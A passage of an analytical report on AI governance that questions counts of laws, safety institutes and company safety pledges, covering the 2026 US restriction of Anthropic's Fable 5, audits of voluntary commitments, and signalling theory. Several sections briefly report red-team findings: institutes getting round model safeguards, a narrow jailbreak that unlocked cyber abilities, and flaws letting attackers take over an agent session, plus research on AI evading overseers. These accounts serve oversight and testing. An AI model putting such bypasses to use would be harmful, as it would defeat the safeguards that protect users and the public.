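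The World Internet Conference found a similar pattern by a different method. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. More than half had what it called relatively stable arrangements for laws, policies and ethical rules. Seven had such arrangements for the resources and capacity to implement governance, six for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and five for reducing risks and controlling deployment. Contributors to the report included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, all of which develop AI. Relying on public information also favours countries that publish a lot about their own arrangements. A country can also have a stable reporting system that no company uses.

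### Whether weights would fix the count

Scores like these allow a weighted count to replace a raw one, so that a binding duty on developers might earn ten points and a study commission one. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores AI policies on how strongly they emphasise five goals, including safety, civil rights and industrial policy. It does not try to judge whether a policy works. They argue that every such framework involves value judgements about what to measure and how to weight it, and that the best remedy is to make those judgements visible.

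The federal data support different conclusions about the government's priorities depending on the scoring rule, and each of the three rules here is defensible. Security weaknesses in AI systems rank first by number of documents that mention them, with 332. If only documents with specific measures count, failures of governance come first, with 107 documents to 73 for security weaknesses, and competitive pressure between developers drops from fourth place to ninth. If the score is the share of mentions that go into detail, exposure to toxic content comes first, although only 38 documents mention it.

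The three state laws can be ranked in the same way. Suppose a law earns one point each for being in force by the end of 2026, requiring incident reports within 72 hours, requiring an annual outside audit, and having a regulator that can add reporting duties, as New York's new office can. Tripling the points for one feature can put any of the three states first, depending on the feature.

| Weights | California | New York | Illinois |
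|---|---|---|---|
| All features equal | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Triple for being in force | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Triple for power to add duties | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Triple for an outside audit | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Weights can also change the direction of a trend. States had enacted 121 AI laws by July 1 in 2025 and 109 by the same date in 2026, so the raw count fell. Adding the Illinois act, signed five days later, and counting it as *w* ordinary laws brings the 2026 score to 109 + *w*. The 2025 score stays at 121, because California and New York had not enacted their frontier laws by that point in the year. Any weight above 12 therefore turns the fall into a rise. Over the full year, a heavier weight instead lowers 2026 relative to 2025, which had two frontier laws to 2026's one. Whoever sets the weights must also decide whether New York's amendment, which cuts fines by 90%, should add to the score or subtract from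 it.

Some comparisons don't need weights. Once the Illinois act is fully in force in 2028, it will match or exceed California's law on all four features, so no set of positive weights will rank it lower, and it will rank higher if the audit or the faster reporting is given any weight. The order of Illinois and New York will still depend on whether an outside audit is worth more than a regulator's power to add duties.

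## Safety institutes: their number and their work

To enforce a duty to test frontier models, a government needs staff who can run or check the tests, and few governments had any before 2023. Governments set up safety institutes partly to fill that gap. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI safety. A year later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with ten members. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

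A government could join the network without having an institute, so two institutes in 2023 and ten members in 2024 do not show a fivefold increase in the capacity to test AI. Australia was a founding member but announced its own institute only a year later. India announced an institute in January 2025 but does not appear in the network's December 2025 membership list.

In December 2025 the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The two original institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, so a search for "AI safety institutes" would now miss both.

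### What the new names changed

The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change seems to have made little difference to its work on severe risks. It still lists among its research areas alignment, the control of misaligned systems, and whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade their overseers. It also still tests leading models before their release and publishes findings. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a reporter's visit in May 2026, when four of the institute's experts were trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. In July the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber risk (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget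 tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Testing also continued after this change. Under earlier agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the centre's parent agency access to major new models before and after release. CAISI was still testing Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026.

The larger changes, to the centre's leadership and work, came in 2026. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By October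 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters (2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that critics of that move worry officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise funding for it. A count of institutes would have shown one for the United States throughout these changes.

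### Five members compared

| Member | Main role | Budget and staff | Legal powers over developers | Access to models before release | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Testing laboratory | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | None | By agreement | Test findings, trend reports, free testing tools |
| United States | Standards office that tests models | $10 million a year | None of its own | By agreement | Public reports until 2026 |
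| EU AI Office | Regulator | Over 140 staff, more than 40 of them on safety | Can demand documents, evaluate models, order recalls; Commission can fine | Can require access to models on the EU market | Guidelines and a code of practice |
| Japan | Coordinating body | Secretariat inside a government IT agency | None | No legal right | Guides to evaluating and attacking models |
| Canada | Research funder | C$50 million over five years at launch | None | No legal right | Research it funds |

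A count of members gives these five bodies equal weight. Their roles also overlap. The British institute gives out more than £15 million in research grants, and the European Commission says the AI Office both promotes AI and enforces rules on it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps a catalogue of AI policies, lists the whole office as one policy initiative.

The British institute's budget is about eight times that of the US centre, although most leading developers are American. Institutes also need access to models, and the British institute depends on companies to let it see theirs early. The US centre's original agreements covered only two companies and did not provide for public reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

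Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models and enforce their duties under the AI Act without their consent (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph (2026)), the office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. A company that refuses access risks the Act's maximum fine for model providers, which is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act covers models that companies offer in the EU, so these powers probably matter more after a release than before one.

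The network itself has no such powers. Its members exchange methods, and the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises what they have agreed on. They agree, for instance, that evaluators should state their objective before they begin, report their uncertainty and make their results repeatable. Members and companies had not settled whether an evaluation should rest on an explicit theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, or which results evaluators should keep secret. Shared methods could make tests in ten places easier to compare, but this applies only to members that run tests.

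### Form without function

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments in poor countries often fail to carry out their own policies, use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for institutions that copy the form of effective ones without their function. They compare these institutions to harmless snakes that have the colours of venomous ones. In *Building State Capability* (2017) they argue that reforms that create such institutions persist because donors can see a new agency or a modern statute much more easily than they can see whether it works, so a government keeps its funding and reputation by creating one. Meyer and Rowan made a similar argument about companies that adopt procedures to look legitimate, but isomorphic mimicry can involve copying a whole institution.

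An AI institute could bring its government similar rewards, such as a place in an international network and something to announce at a summit. Mimicry does not describe the British institute, which does the work its name implies, and it describes the US centre only loosely. The US centre acquired a function but has since lost part of it, while keeping its place in the network. Counting institutes does not reveal this kind of decline or mimicry.

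The usual reply is that new bodies need years to build capacity, and the AI Office's history gives this some support. The Commission set it up in January 2024, more than two and a half years before it could enforce any rules. When it had just over 125 staff, it still had no head of its safety unit or lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By 2026 it had more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Forkast, a news site, reported that the office sent formal information requests to more than 30 model providers in late August and issued no fines in its first month of enforcement.

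A few months without a fine are weak evidence that the office is ineffective. Christoph compares the office's work with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Early cases produced no fines in the first year, but platforms took compliance more seriously once the Commission began asking questions. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn against giving a young organisation more than it can handle, because it may end up only appearing to do the work.

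But youth alone doesn't explain why other institutes have few technical staff, since the British one had more than 100 within about three years of opening. A maturing institute should also fill posts and publish more over time, whereas the US centre, which is as old as the British one, has lost staff and published less. The institutes may also have little time to mature. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, when the models could be very different from those the office is learning to evaluate now.

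### Tests that changed a safeguard

Developers have sometimes changed a safeguard because of an institute's findings. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That month Anthropic said that the British and American institutes had found ways around its safeguards, and that it responded to one of these by restructuring the safeguards instead of patching the single flaw.

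Both accounts come from companies with an interest in showing that cooperation works, but they are still better evidence of progress than the institutes' existence because they describe a specific fault and its repair. No institute's test stopped a release in any of these cases. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it cited its own standards.

Anthropic's Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, is a more complicated case. It came out together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which only a few trusted partners could use for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range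 of dangerous abilities at once. Amazon researchers then found a narrower method, and the US government restricted both models.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The discovery that led to the new safeguard therefore came from a company. CAISI's tests may have helped the models return to the market, but it is hard to tell how much, because the centre had reportedly been told to stop publishing its own reports and the public learned of its verdict through Anthropic.

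### The federal restrictions of 2026

Shortly before it restricted Fable 5, the US government adopted a voluntary policy on testing. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify based on their cyber capabilities. The agency that houses CAISI is only consulted. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that some officials wanted national security bodies to handle the work. The order also states that its testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

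Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone.

The order was a private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that it was most likely issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to limit sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one "unprecedented".

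The evidence is disputed. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter, which Reuters obtained, raised the danger of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more serious version, in which Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

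Anthropic replied that the method had exposed some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account, though much of it comes from Anthropic.

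The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. While they were in place, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI did this at the administration's request, although it said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. In July the administration was dictating who could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

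### Whether a tally would record them

These decisions affected frontier models more directly than almost any law in the tallies, but the usual counts would miss most of them.

| Decision in 2026 | Form | Likely treatment in a count of AI laws or regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing, June 2 | Published executive order | Counted as a federal regulation |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Private letter | Missed |
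| Limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26 | Request to the company | Missed |
| Testing framework, August | Unpublished document | Missed |

Stanford HAI searches the official register, so its count would include the June 2 order, a policy that developers may decline, but not the letter, a command that took two models offline worldwide.

One tracker, Digital Policy Alert, did record the suspension. Its entry, *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, lists it as an "export ban" under international trade and gives the dates it began and was revoked. Stanford HAI's count of enacted national laws draws on the same database but would omit the suspension. The tracker's source for the directive is Anthropic's announcement, so a similar order might have gone unrecorded if the company that received it had not announced it.

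Counting such restrictions would not make the total easier to interpret, because they too can be a response to growing danger. A count of government actions would also leave out delays that companies choose themselves. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

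## Whether companies kept their pledges

AI companies have made two main sets of safety promises to governments, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Both are voluntary, and neither made a regulator responsible for checking whether companies kept them. Academics and nonprofits have tried to check, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

### The White House commitments

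Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments cover:

- red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses
- sharing information about risks
- protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run
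- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- watermarking
- public reporting
- research on risks to society
- work on problems such as climate change and cancer

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own publications through 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The two scorers disagreed partly because promises such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" are vague.

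In the version published in October 2025, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores for protecting model weights averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. In the results of a later version, the overall average is 53% and the average for protecting model weights is 23%. Most of the change comes from Palantir, which is among the zeros in the published abstract but has full marks in the later results table. An average over 16 companies and three indicators can change a lot when researchers rescore one company.

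Watermarking had by far the highest average, at 92%, but many companies earned those points without doing anything, because they make no models that produce audio or images. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average in the later version falls from 53% to 47%. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies have a commercial reason to report that anyway.

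On the information-sharing indicators, companies earned credit more easily for joining a forum than for sharing information. All 16 earned the point for joining a forum on AI safety, because all belonged to a consortium set up under the US government. Only seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

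Sixteen companies made eight commitments each, so a count of signatures would record 128 promises. According to the later results table, companies earned every available point on 24 of them, including 14 for watermarking. For the other seven commitments, companies fully kept 10 of 112 promises, or about 9%. Partial follow-through was much more common.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They doubt that the gap arose because the early signers had more time to publish evidence, since both groups had more than 15 months. If the early signers would have complied anyway (a selection effect), their high scores are little evidence of what signing achieved.

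### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks and, according to the UK government, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025).

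Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. Some companies caught up later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that four more companies had joined by December 2025, bringing the total to 20, and that 12 companies had published a framework.

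| Position in December 2025 | Original 16 | Four later signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Published something narrower | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Published no framework | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The two companies in the middle row are IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the six without any framework as 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Therefore, 60% of signatories kept this part of the promise, or 70% if IBM and Samsung count.

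Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul promise to check, because anyone can see whether a document exists. Whether a company would hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check and depends partly on what its framework commits it to.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how AI companies manage risk. It wants better risk management and more accountability for private developers, according to a statement quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. Its study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and followed an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who also worked on this study, and others. SaferAI's own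 staff had therefore helped to write the standard it used to score companies.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that matched the best promise any AI company has already made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Best practice of all peers combined | Median company |
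|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Immature science is unlikely to explain these scores, since companies in other industries have had internal auditors and risk officers for decades. A lack of known methods probably explains more of the gap in risk analysis, where even the combined best practice reaches only 39%. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

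Many frameworks also leave the company free to decide later what to do. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major steps, including a pause in development. Several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released, which could allow standards to fall across the industry while each company stays within its own rules. An outsider may find that no conduct would clearly break such a promise.

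The study covers what companies wrote down, so it cannot show whether they followed their frameworks in practice. Stelling and colleagues also say they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

Scores like these go out of date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. The framework that scored 34% is no longer in force. None of these revisions would have changed a count of companies with frameworks, whether they strengthened or weakened the policy.

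### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) considers more than documents. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk from AI, and it publishes the index partly to put reputational pressure on companies. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff used public sources and a survey to gather evidence on nine companies up to June 3. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

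No company earned more than a C+ overall. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The index also records which voluntary commitments each company had signed, so readers can roughly compare signatures with grades.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Signed the EU code of practice | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes | Yes | B- |
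| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Yes | Declined | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Yes | No | No public position | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No | No | No public position | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | No | No public position | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Yes | No | Yes | F |

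The seven companies that signed at Seoul include both the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked in the index. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Mistral still had no framework 16 months after the deadline. Mistral ranked last even though it had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Meta, which declined to sign the EU code, ranked fourth.

The last column is the index's closest measure of results. It covers safety test scores, reported incidents, privacy and military use, among other things. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, did better on it than Meta and xAI, which have one. These grades concern everyday harms more than catastrophic ones, and nine companies are too few for a reliable correlation. Even so, the table gives little reason to rely on a signature or a published framework instead of looking at what a company does.

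The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some of the new versions, including Anthropic's, make a pause depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that some companies weakened commitments when revising their frameworks, usually without explanation. All four still count as Seoul signatories with a published framework, so a count of signatories or of frameworks would not show these changes.

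OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower overall grades than in the previous edition half a year earlier, and only Meta received a higher one. The institute had added two indicators and one reviewer since then, so a small change in a grade may not reflect a change in the company.

### The index's finding on Europe

The Future of Life Institute calls Mistral's last place "European dissonance" because Mistral is the top AI company in the EU, which leads in AI safety regulation. This is a good reason not to judge a region's companies by the number or strictness of its laws. But it is weak evidence about whether the EU's rules work, because Mistral is the only European company in the index and the rules also cover the American companies at the top. The institute also stopped collecting evidence two months before the AI Office could begin to enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

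Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safeguards (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one on stopping users from removing safeguards by further training. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised, since a company that releases open models can still publish one.

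### How far to trust the grades

Axios notes that several members of the panel, such as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share the institute's concern about advanced AI. A panel less worried about catastrophe might have given higher grades, especially on "existential safety", where six companies received an F, Google DeepMind a D, and Anthropic and OpenAI a D+. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, because a harsh reviewer is likely to give every company lower grades.

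Some of the indicators also count pledges. Of the ten on information sharing, one records whether a company signed at Seoul, another whether it signed the EU code, and a third whether it answered the institute's own survey. A fourth records whether it endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute supports such a ban. The chief executive of Z.ai signed the letter, but nobody in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. Z.ai still received an F for existential safety.

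Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and those five hold the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers more to credit. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in this edition, the first in which it did not respond.

The audits are not fully independent of each other either. The institute graded frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so it is unsurprising that both ranked Anthropic first in that area.

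### What reading the evidence cannot show

All three audits depend heavily on what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues gave a zero to companies that had done nothing, but also to those that had acted and kept it private. Only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. The 17% average therefore reflects what companies have disclosed more than how secure the weights are. Scores could also be too high, because the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

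Quality is also hard to judge from outside. Under a yes-or-no indicator, a week of red-teaming by a few contractors can earn the same point as months of work by specialists. Wang and colleagues credited Meta for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They did this to apply the same minimum standard to every company, but they question whether such vague promises mean much.

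The most serious gap in the evidence is what would have happened without the pledge. Suppose companies that sign a pledge raise their safety scores from 50 to 60 over two years, while companies that do not sign go from 30 to 45. An audit at the end would show the signers 15 points ahead, and a comparison over time would show that they had improved by 10 points. Both results look like success, but the non-signers improved by 15 points. If the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace, signing reduced the signers' improvement by 5 points.

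To tell whether a pledge changed companies' behavior, researchers need companies that did not sign, measurements from before and after the pledge, and an outcome they can measure the same way in both groups. The audits of AI pledges don't adequately meet any of these requirements, though research on the chemical industry has met all three.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US trade association for chemical makers responded a few years later with a programme called Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and other matters. Companies had to take part to belong to the association. Like the AI pledges, the programme in its early years had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

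Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants above a certain size must report their releases of listed chemicals, whether or not their owners belong to the industry's association. Because large plants and plants in dirtier lines of business release more, King and Lenox estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type, and measured how far each company was above or below that level. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They followed members and non-members from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

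Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme had sped up its members' progress, and attributed this to the lack of sanctions. Without sanctions, a company could benefit from the reputation of membership while leaving the effort to others.

The result does not prove that joining made companies worse, because members differed from non-members in ways that plant size and type may not capture. For example, companies that expected trouble cutting pollution may have had more reason to join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether a plant's owner would join from the regulatory pressure on the owner's other plants, which could push a company to join but should have little direct effect on pollution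 at the plant in question. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants in the sample, so an auditor who looked only at members could have seen their emissions fall and credited the programme.

By contrast, a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69%. Both findings can be true, because an accident can destroy a company's own plant and injure its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on neighbours. Members therefore had more to gain by following the codes on accidents. Responsible Care was not simply an empty promise, and a study of only one outcome would have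 been misleading.

It is unclear which of these results applies better to AI. A frontier developer would suffer if people traced a disaster to its model, which makes catastrophic risk look more like an accident. But most of the harm from an AI-assisted biological attack would fall on other people, as it does with pollution.

A similar study of the AI pledges would be difficult. Nearly all leading American developers signed both sets of commitments, so there are few comparable non-signatories. In the institute's index, only Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not signed at Seoul, and both operate under Chinese rules, which differ from American ones in many ways. Researchers would also need an equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, with the same measurements for every developer, starting before the first pledge in July 2023.

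## When a pledge is evidence: cheap talk and costly signals

Even when observers can't compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, they can learn something from a pledge by asking which companies would have found it worthwhile to sign. If a careless developer would have signed as readily as a careful one, the signature is no evidence of care.

Economists have studied this problem since Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers employers who cannot tell which applicants are productive. In Spence's example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs an unproductive worker 1 and a productive worker only 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education then raises a worker's pay by 1, which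 is worth it for productive workers, who spend 0.75, but not for unproductive workers, who would spend 1.5. Employers can therefore use education to tell the two apart.

A pledge can separate careful companies from careless ones in the same way, but only if the two have reason to choose differently. Suppose observers give every company that signs a reputation for care, which is worth 5 to any of them. On the same scale, the burden of keeping the pledge is 2 for a careful company, which already does most of what the pledge requires, and 10 for a careless one.

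| Pledge | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain | Who signs | Chance that a signer is careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced, careless developer's cost is 10 | 3 | −5 | Careful only | 100% |
| Enforced, careless developer's cost is 4 | 3 | 1 | Both | 50% |
| Unenforced | 5 | 5 | Both | 50% |

The pledge is informative only if 5 lies between the two costs. In the second row, both developers bear a real cost, but the pledge doesn't help observers tell them apart. It could still reduce risk, because enforcement makes the careless developer behave better. It would then work as a commitment, which changes what a party does later, rather than as a signal, which reveals what kind of party it already is. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes the two as alternative mechanisms that scholars had often confused.

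Observers may also become wary once they realise that careless developers sign. If the reward is proportional to the chance that a signer is careful, a quarter of careless developers end up signing in the second row, and a signature raises the estimated chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 80%. In the third row everybody still signs, because signing is free.

Enforcement is rarely certain, so a careless developer can also sign and then break its promise. If it has a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed 25 to deter it from signing. For a voluntary commitment, any deterrent has to come from damage to the company's reputation or business.

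### When free statements carry information

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that it can still inform a listener whose interests are close enough to the speaker's.

Their main example can be adapted to AI. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the developer knows it. A regulator wants the strictness of the rules to equal the risk, while the developer wants them 0.1 less strict. The regulator cannot trust an exact figure, because the developer would always understate it. But the developer can credibly report whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The regulator then sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A developer whose model has a risk of 0.8 would like rules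 of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it tells the truth. If the developer wants rules at least 0.25 less strict than the regulator does, no cheap talk is credible.

In this example, a warning narrows the risk to a range 0.3 wide, while a reassurance narrows it only to a range 0.7 wide. A developer's statement that its model is dangerous therefore usually deserves more weight than a statement that it is safe, although some companies may benefit from making a product sound powerful. Governments and developers both want to stop a terrorist from using a model to make a pathogen, so a developer's private warning about a flaw in its safeguards can be believable even if it is cheap talk. Their interests differ more over how soon to release a profitable model.

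### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists have applied the theory to states that want rivals to believe their threats and promises. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two methods. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they back down. The penalty often comes from voters at home.

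In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek added two more mechanisms by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for the research centre CSET, applies all four to AI.

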